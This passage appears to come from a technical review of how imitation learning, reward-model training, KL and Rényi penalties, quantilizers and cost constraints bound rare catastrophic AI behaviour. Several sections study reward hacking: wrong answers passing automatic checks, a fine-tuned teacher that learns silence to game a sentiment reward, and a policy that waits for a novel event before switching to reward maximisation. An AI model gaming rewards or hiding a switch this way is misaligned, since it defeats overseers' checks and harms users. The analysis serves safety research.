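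Foster and colleagues build on a similar idea. If the learner and such a demonstrator run side by side, with the same random events in the environment, their episodes are identical until the first different action. The chance of any difference is therefore the same whether one follows the demonstrator or the learner. If total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, the learner's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most R times that chance. Log loss controls the chance of a difference over whole episodes, which gives a shortfall of at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. The older analysis had an extra factor equal to the number of steps.

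This "horizon-free" result depends on two conditions. First, the policy must share its parameters across steps, as most neural networks do, because a separate policy for each step would make log|Π| grow with the length of the episode. Second, the demonstrator's policy must be one of the candidates. If even the best candidate has some error per step, the bound on the lost reward can again grow with the number of steps, and extra recordings don't remove that error.

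In the paper's experiments, the learner had the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so the second condition held. The learner's shortfall didn't increase noticeably with episode length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. The shortfall did increase with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex demonstrator network.

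When the demonstrator acts randomly, the guarantee on average reward is weaker, and the shortfall generally falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The failure bound in the previous section doesn't change, since it applies to any demonstrator that never fails.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a different answer to compounding errors. The learner runs its own policy, the demonstrator labels each situation the learner reached with the action the demonstrator would have taken there, and the learner trains on these labels before trying again. This teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes. The average shortfall is at most about μH log|Π|/n, where H is the number of steps and μ is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

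Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning across all problems in which the demonstrator's policy is on the list and shares parameters across steps. DAgger can still do far better on some problems. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the correction.

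DAgger is better suited to simulators than to real roads, because the learner has to reach a bad state before the demonstrator can show it how to recover. If one wrong action can kill someone, μ is very large and the bound is useless, as Christiano's low-stakes bound is when a single decision can be catastrophic.

### Demonstrators that sometimes fail

Few demonstrators have a perfect record. If the demonstrator fails with probability p and the learner with probability q, the Hellinger distance gives

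(√q − √p)² ≤ D²

Suppose the demonstrator fails once in 10,000 episodes and log(|Π|/δ) is again 50. After a million recorded episodes, the learner's failure rate is at most 4 in 10,000. After 100 million, it lies between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. More data rules out a learner much safer than the demonstrator as well as a more dangerous one. (Foster and colleagues give a tighter inequality, q ≤ 2p + D², but the case of 4 in 10,000 violates it under their own definition of the distance. Doubling the last term fixes this.)

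A learner can need a very large number of recordings to outperform the demonstrator that produced them. Sriraman and colleagues consider a demonstrator that follows a good policy but, at each step, takes an action from a separate noise distribution with probability η. The learner is trained only on the noisy behavior and must match the good policy. Even if it is given an exact description of the noise, the number of recordings it needs can grow as (1 − η)^(−H) for episodes of H steps. With noise in 1% of steps, this factor is less than 3 for 100 steps but about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Only about 1 in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps is free of noise, so in bad cases the recordings rarely include the situations that the good policy would reach late in an episode.

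The exponential growth disappears if the learner asks the noisy demonstrator for advice in the situations the learner reaches. A bad answer then makes one label wrong but doesn't change what happens in the rest of the episode. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with H in general, and under some conditions it doesn't depend on H at all.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by having one language model teach another to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With an accurate teacher, the student learned fastest through ordinary behavior cloning. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 20%, and every token after the first error. The student learned nothing from more than a million interactions with either cloning or standard versions of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers. It reached perfect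 accuracy with the paper's modified versions, in which the student always writes its most probable token while collecting advice, as it will in use.

These results concern average accuracy under frequent, random errors. If a demonstrator makes the same rare mistake every time a certain situation comes up, asking it again won't help.

### Actions on a continuous scale

A language model can choose exactly the same token as its demonstrator, but a self-driving car is unlikely to choose exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how this difference can make the failure bound uninformative. From n exact examples of a smooth steering rule, a learner can get the angle right to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching the angle exactly is still zero. If both policies are deterministic, the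 Hellinger distance in the bound is then at its maximum, however small the steering errors are.

Small errors can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. In some constructed problems, a learner's prediction error on the demonstrator's data shrinks steadily with more recordings, but its error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05^H as large, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, whether or not the demonstrator is controlling it. The demonstrator incurs no cost in these problems, but the learner incurs a cost of this amplified size with at least some fixed probability.

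The proof uses two possible worlds, each with a demonstrator that keeps its own world stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but a poor imitation. Any learner that imitates the recordings well therefore risks destabilizing the system. In a simulation of such a problem, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tried.

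The result covers learners with smooth, memoryless policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. It does not always apply to more complicated policies. But if the system is unstable without the demonstrator's control, the worst case is exponential for every method that learns only from ordinary recordings.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common remedies. In the first, action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the system again. If the system is stable by itself, fairly short chunks are enough to keep errors from growing with the length of the episode, because the system has time to settle before the policy reacts to its own mistakes.

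The other remedy is to disturb the demonstrator. For example, engineers could add small random nudges to the steering while a person drives, and record the corrections the person intended. They would also record some driving without nudges, because training only on disturbed episodes can leave a permanent error. The method works even for some systems that are unstable on their own, as long as their behavior is smooth and the demonstrator keeps them stable. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't require repeated rounds of questions.

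Zhang and colleagues measure the learner's error at each step as its squared distance from the demonstrator's states and actions, capped at 1. They sum these errors over each episode and average the totals across episodes. A low average limits how often large deviations occur. If the learner is ever a full unit away, that episode's total is at least 1, so with an average of 0.001 this can happen in at most one episode in 1,000. The limit is much weaker for small deviations. If a deviation of a tenth of a unit is dangerous, it may add only 0.01 to an episode's total, so with the same average it could happen in up to 10% of episodes.

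Robotics engineers often divide actions into bins so that a model like those used for text can predict a bin instead of exact numbers. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that log loss then works well if the system is stable and the policy's choice of bins changes smoothly from one situation to the next. The rounding error grows only polynomially with episode length, but extra recordings don't remove it. Quantizers that learn how to group actions can have small errors on the demonstrator's data and still cause large losses when the robot acts, because they are more likely than regular bins to violate the smoothness condition.

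### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner for environments that never restart where, in the paper's example, the learner has only one car and doesn't get another if that one is wrecked. Maximum likelihood selects one policy that fits the recorded demonstrations. This imitator instead keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and acts by itself only to the extent that those models agree.

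It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of models, each with a prior weight for how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
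4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator braking and 0.1 to accelerating, while another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, accelerates with probability 0.1 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If any kept model assigns zero probability to the demonstrator accelerating, the imitator never accelerates without querying first.

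As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is. Including the times it asks the demonstrator to act, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the chance of asking at that step. This bounds KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), the reverse of the divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes, so the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do, though it may miss some of the demonstrator's behavior.

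The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The imitator's lifetime risk of causing a catastrophe that the demonstrator would never cause is therefore at most α/w. The imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often, though it may never stop.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of events that the demonstrator would rarely cause, but this bound is numerically very weak. With two possible actions, a prior weight of 1/2 for the true model, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about e^(−49,000). It therefore gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-billion accident.

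The limit on questions is just as pessimistic. In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and has about half a million models of the travel agent it replaces. With α = 10^(−14), it asked about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in 20 runs. If all models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

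The theory assumes nothing about how the environment works, but it requires the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Designers also have to set α well below the true model's prior weight without knowing that weight. The bounds on events require that neither the environment nor the demonstrator react differently depending on who chose an action. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks, whereas the judge in Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* has no time to review an agent's moves.

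The method also requires a lot of computation. The imitator has to update and compare every model on its list, and the number of possible models doubles with each extra bit needed to describe one. Cohen and colleagues show that the method is computable for a list of all programs that run in linear time, but even this version is far from practical. They cite experiments in which a learner became more robust by asking for help when several trained imitators disagreed. This related method takes less computation, but the theorems don't cover it, since all the trained imitators could share the same mistake.

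## Theory: what maximizing a reward model's average score guarantees

At best, imitation reproduces the demonstrator's behavior, including the mistakes. Preference training can do better than the demonstrator because a rater only has to recognize a better answer, not write one. It averages twice, first when the reward model pools the choices of many raters and again when the chatbot is trained to maximize the average score.

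### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers, u(a) and u(b), into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that probability to 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood.

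The score of an answer that no rater saw has no effect on this likelihood, so the comparisons leave it undetermined. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on squared scores to make the solution unique. If each answer's score can be adjusted freely, the penalty gives every unrated answer a score of exactly 0, which is also the average over all answers. A neural network instead extrapolates from answers that look similar. It may well give an unrated catastrophic answer a low score, but no rater has confirmed that score.

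Adding catastrophic answers to the comparisons helps only partly, since raters record which answer is better but not by how much. An answer that would get someone killed and one that is merely rude can both lose every comparison with a polite, correct answer.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a program rewards every answer that passes a check, such as code that passes a set of tests. Some wrong answers pass too. The training record looks the same whether or not this happens, so no monitor can detect the errors from the record alone. A correction based only on the record also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones. The problem can grow during training, because wrong answers have more influence on further training as their share of the accepted answers rises.

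Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to check whether they are actually correct. In their language model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend. But if catastrophes are very rare, a random audit would probably not include any.

### What pooling raters hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

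They prove that, if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. How bad an answer is for a rater affects its score only if it changes someone's vote. Suppose 99% of raters slightly prefer the first of two answers, but that answer would be disastrous for the other 1%. Without the penalty on squared scores, the first answer's fitted score exceeds the second's by log 99, or about 4.6, however severe the disaster is.

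If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, pooling still produces scores that rank answers by their average value to raters. Ignoring how strongly raters feel also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences. But no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons.

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and another predicts the probability of each of several fixed score levels. The range widens when raters disagree about an answer. Developers can rank answers by the low end of the range, which penalizes answers that some raters strongly oppose or that score very badly on some criteria.

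Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They did not label which was which for the model. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
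|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same model, ranked by its 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, ranked by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low end of the predicted range roughly halved the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Predicting a range without ranking by its low end made the jailbreak results worse. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so it measures what behavior the scores would encourage. Developers who know which criterion each rater applied can instead train a separate cost model, as in Safe RLHF.

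The ranges represent disagreement among judgments, not a lack of data. If no rater has seen anything like a certain catastrophe, nothing in particular would make the model give it a wide range.

### What a KL budget permits

The second stage maximizes the average score minus β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy), where β sets the strength of the penalty and the reference policy is usually the model that fine-tuning starts from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible policy for this objective:

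π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that errors in the score carry over into the probabilities this formula gives. If the reward model wrongly gives catastrophic answers one point more than all others and β is 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Catastrophic answers with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy then occur about 2% of the time. With an error of 1.5 points, they occur about 77% of the time. If the reward model instead correctly gave them one point less than all others, their odds would fall by the same factor, to about 1 in 22 billion.

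We can also ask what a limit on KL divergence permits when nothing is known about the scores. As with maximum likelihood, we sort all episodes into those that contain the event and those that don't, but now the order of the two distributions is reversed. If the event has probability p under the reference policy and q under the new one, a KL budget of ε requires

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ ε

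*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality to calculate how far a model must move from its reference to solve a hard problem reliably. Merging the episodes into two groups ignores changes within each group. *ThinkSafe* (2026) writes out the terms for these changes, which are zero if the new policy changes only how often the event happens, so such a policy reaches the limit exactly.

If an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a KL divergence limit of 0.1 nats allows training to raise it to about 1.2%, and a limit of 5 nats allows about 41%. The smaller limit permits a 12,000-fold increase because the divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the increase, and the new probability is still small. A much safer reference policy helps little, since the same limits still allow about 0.7% and 27% if it produces the event once in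 a billion episodes. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below 1 in 100,000 would take a limit of about 0.000014 nats.

These budgets apply to whole episodes, so an average of 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens uses 5 nats. Maximizing reward favors using the budget to make the event more likely only if the reward model scores the event highly.

### Limits on probability ratios

Some systems draw n answers to each prompt from the unchanged reference policy and return the one with the highest score. They can return a catastrophic answer only if at least one of the n samples is catastrophic, so the probability is at most n times the reference policy's. If the reference policy gives a catastrophic answer with probability one in a million, a system that draws 100 samples returns one with probability at most one in 10,000, even if the reward model scores catastrophic answers highest.

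*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for 100 samples. Sampling this way makes any event at most 100 times as common as it is under the base policy. Another policy with the same divergence could make a one-in-a-million event 300,000 times as common, so that it happens about 30% of the time. The KL value alone can't distinguish these two policies.

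Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar limit in a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative measure of harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, which is 100 for the top 1%.

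*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that a quantilizer's guarantee is the best of its kind. Suppose designers know only that the harm their score omits averages at most k when people choose the actions. A quantilizer then loses at most k/q to that harm, and no policy with the same largest probability ratio can guarantee a better result. If a policy ever takes an action that people never take, its loss has no limit.

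The guarantee assumes that the benefits the score leaves out are limited, even if the harms are not. If the benefits were also unlimited, a huge hidden benefit from one action could cancel a huge hidden harm from another in the demonstrators' average, so a good average would not rule out the harm. Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Conventional reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. Compared with plain imitation, the most selective quantilizer was clearly better in a hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in a driving task and in pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

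The limit also has to apply to the whole episode. Suppose a catastrophe takes three unusual replies in a row, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1 in 100, so it produces the catastrophe once in a million conversations. If those replies score highest, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at every turn produces the catastrophe every time. If it picks from the top 1% of complete conversations, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

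### Heavy-tailed errors

The event calculation leaves out how much a policy gains by making an event more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this gain depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

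If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues construct such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Answers scoring above t then add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so for any fixed c the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

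For example, suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 episodes, and behaves essentially like the reference policy in the rest, raises the average by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors, the higher average brings no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimization achieves nothing. The extreme episodes don't have to be disasters, but nothing in the construction keeps them harmless.

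With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in the average score. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. Independence is essential because if errors affect only answers of middling quality, for example, the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors, and selecting for very high scores yields answers no better than average.

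Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal. The larger model's results on random sequences were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot also looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

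These results suggest that extreme errors were not a serious problem for those two models. But 16,000 samples would probably miss anything that happens once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true value, which would explain why earlier experiments found that quality fell under heavy optimization even though scores look light-tailed. A cap on the score rules out runaway averages, but moderate errors still matter. When β is 0.1, wrongly scoring one answer a point above another multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 22,000.

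### Penalties that grow faster with the ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and reference probabilities, so a huge ratio in a few episodes adds little to it. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, then subtracts 1. In the Rényi family of divergences, order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. The table gives the highest probability that each divergence allows for an event with a reference probability of one in a million.

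| Budget in nats | KL (order 1) | Rényi, order 2 | Largest ratio (infinite order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

Chi-squared divergence also limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If the model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is e, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most e × √(1 + χ²). With an e of 0.1 and a χ² of 3, the bound is 0.2. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a bound of this form to show that a chi-squared penalty can cancel the extra error that optimization creates. A penalty that is too weak lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors too much, and one that is too strong keeps the policy too close to the reference.

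This is still a guarantee about averages. An error of 100 points on one answer in a million adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of 0.1 on every answer, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could still be off by 100 points on a rare answer.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to every Rényi order above 1. A fixed budget then limits the average score even when scores are heavy-tailed, as long as extreme scores become rare faster than any power law. The example with probability 1/t³ doesn't meet this condition. The proven limit rules out unbounded average scores, but it can be loose for small changes because it stays above zero as the budget approaches zero.

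They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters after raising the reward scores to powers of up to 10, which kept the ranking of answers but made extreme scores much larger. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the answers first improved and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings generally rose and then leveled off. They found the same contrast when the policy could exploit a reward model with strings of nonsensical tokens. All these runs used the same penalty weight, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The ratings came from other reward models, not people, and didn't measure rare harms.

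### When the reference policy is only an imitation

KL penalties have one absolute guarantee. If the reference policy never does something, a policy with finite KL divergence from it never does it either. But the reference policy is a learned imitation of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how the guarantee can fail to cover things people never do. Suppose people never delete a user's files, the reference policy does so in one conversation in 1,000, and the new policy copies the reference policy exactly. The reference policy's KL loss from imitating people is only 0.001 nats and the new policy's KL penalty is zero, but the KL divergence from the new policy to the people is infinite.

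Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns probability to every computable model of the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For each model there is another that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing reward. Both models fit the past data equally well, and the switch needs little extra code, so the imitator gives the second model some probability. A reward-maximizing policy can therefore wait for the event and then switch too, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below roughly the length of that extra code. More demonstrations reduce this problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

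Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's over the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

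If making an event certain takes 10 nats of KL divergence, the event has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the new policy was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total KL budget didn't make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats, silence became more common. The experiment produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and it didn't test the theorem's claim about waiting for an unprecedented event.

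They still consider KL better than some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. They propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the reference policy with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as that imitator's guarantee holds, any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do stays impossible.

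The protection is much weaker for things the demonstrator does very rarely, which a policy within the KL budget can still do often. The imitator is also impractical to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest several trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is strong evidence that the models cover all the plausible alternatives.

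## Theory: objectives that limit the tail or every episode

Designers who know which harms to avoid can assign them a cost and limit that cost directly, instead of relying on a good average score or a small divergence to keep the harms rare. The limit can apply to the average cost, the worst cases or every episode.

### Six kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of an episode. C varies between episodes because the policy and the environment are both partly random.

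| Limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | E[C] ≤ d | The average cost is at most d |
| Chance constraint | P(C > τ) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of episodes cost more than τ |
| CVaR constraint | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst fraction α of episodes cost at most d on average |
| First-order stochastic dominance | P(C > t) ≤ P(C_ref > t) for every t | The policy exceeds each possible threshold no more often than a reference policy does |
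| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | The cost stays within d with probability one |
| Worst-case objective | max over e of E_e[C] ≤ d | The average cost is at most d in every environment e on a list |

A worst-case objective can also use a list of prompts or reward functions, and any of the other limits can replace the average inside the objective.

To see how these limits differ, suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 99.9% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 0.1%. Both have an average cost of 1. A cost of 1 might represent a small delay, and a cost of 1,000 a serious injury.

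| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B | Which policies pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 10 | 0% | 0.1% | Both |
| At most 0.01% of episodes cost more than 10 | 0% | 0.1% | Only A |
| CVaR over the worst 1% at most 10 | 1 | 100 | Only A |
| Cost never above 10 | 1 at most | 1,000 at most | Only A |

The worst 1% of B's episodes consists of the 0.1% with a cost of 1,000 and another 0.9% with a cost of zero, so the average cost is 100. Over the worst 10%, the average cost would be only 10, and B would pass.

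Neither policy dominates the other, because B exceeds a cost of 10 more often and A exceeds a cost of 0 more often. A dominance constraint with B as the reference would therefore reject A, even though A, unlike B, never injures anyone.

The worst-case result depends on where B's failures occur. If B has a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt, its average cost on its worst prompt is 1, the same as A's. If B always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, its average cost on that prompt is 1,000.

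### Which limits imply which

An almost-sure limit of d keeps the cost of an episode at or below d with probability 1, so the average cost and the CVaR are also at most d. A CVaR limit of d over the worst fraction α of episodes implies that the average cost is at most d and that at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d.

A chance constraint limits neither CVaR nor the average cost unless the cost has a maximum. If at most 1% of episodes have a cost above 10 and no episode can have a cost above 1,000, the average is at most 19.9. Without the maximum, the average could be arbitrarily large.

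In the other direction, a limit on the average gives only a weak chance constraint. If costs are never negative and their average is at most d, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction d/τ of episodes can have a cost of τ or more. An average of 1 allows up to 10% of episodes to have a cost of 10 or more. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that this bound is nearly tight, since any violation rate below d/τ is compatible with an average of d. If costs can be negative, as when a cost model scores safe answers below zero, the average doesn't limit the violation rate.

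A policy that dominates its reference is at least as good on average cost, CVaR at every tail fraction, every chance constraint and the highest possible cost. But if the reference injures someone in one episode in 1,000, dominance allows the new policy to do so just as often.

Dominance is hard to train for directly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use a substitute that compares the two policies' costs quantile by quantile (best episodes with best, worst with worst) and adds up the gaps wherever the new policy's cost is lower. They require this total to exceed a minimum, and they note that a positive total doesn't prove dominance. With policy A as the reference, policy B scores 0.999 out of a possible 1 without dominating A. B's cost is lower by 1 at 99.9% of the quantiles, and the substitute ignores the remaining 0.1%, where B's cost is 999 higher.

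Chittepu and colleagues also let designers give more weight to the higher-cost quantiles, which connects dominance to spectral risk measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles, with weights that never decrease as cost rises. Equal weights on all quantiles give the ordinary average, and equal weights on only the worst 1% give CVaR.

### A chance constraint is also an average

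The probability of exceeding a threshold is the average of a cost that is 1 if the episode exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise:

P(C > τ) = E[1{C > τ}]

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes its requirement for robots as an expected cost, so that the same theory covers both chance constraints and ordinary expected costs. A chance constraint is therefore still an average-matching objective in the broad sense, but it averages a different cost.

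With this yes-or-no cost, very safe cases can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the earlier example of nine answers scored −1 and one scored +5, the violation rate is 10% however safe the nine are. Adding more safe episodes still lowers the rate, so a limit of 0.1% permits one disaster for every 999 safe episodes.

The yes-or-no cost also does not measure how far an episode exceeds the threshold. If B's rare cost rose from 1,000 to a billion, its violation rate would stay at 0.1%, but its CVaR over the worst 1% would rise from 100 to 100 million.

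The rate holds only for the stated distribution of episodes. Suppose B fails only on one kind of prompt, which makes up 0.1% of the test data. If a new jailbreak raises that share to 5%, B will fail 5% of the time, even though B hasn't changed. An almost-sure limit still holds after this kind of shift because it depends only on which episodes are possible, not on how common they are. But it doesn't cover situations that the designers' model of the world leaves out.

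Most reinforcement learning algorithms add up costs step by step, but this yes-or-no cost belongs to the whole episode. The traditional solution is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which can be far too strict if those steps come in runs. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) instead adds two memory variables to the state. One records whether the episode has been safe so far, and the other equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. The second variable adds up to 1 in a failed episode and 0 in a safe one, so its expected total equals the probability of failure. In the earlier case where one episode in 1,000 contains a run of 100 unsafe steps, the traditional count is 0.1 per episode and the new one is 0.001.

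Discounting can make the traditional count too lenient instead, because late failures count less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the effect. With 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a limit meant to keep failures to 1% of episodes guarantees only that they stay below about 30%. A stricter limit per step restores the 1% guarantee but makes the method more conservative about early failures.

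### Lagrange multipliers

The most common way to train under an expected-cost constraint is to put a price on the cost. The price, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier, and training maximizes

E[reward] − λ(E[C] − d)

while raising λ whenever the average cost is above d and lowering it, but never below zero, whenever the average is below d. The method relies on strong duality, which means that at the right price, the best penalized score equals the best reward achievable within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for expected-cost constraints if some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

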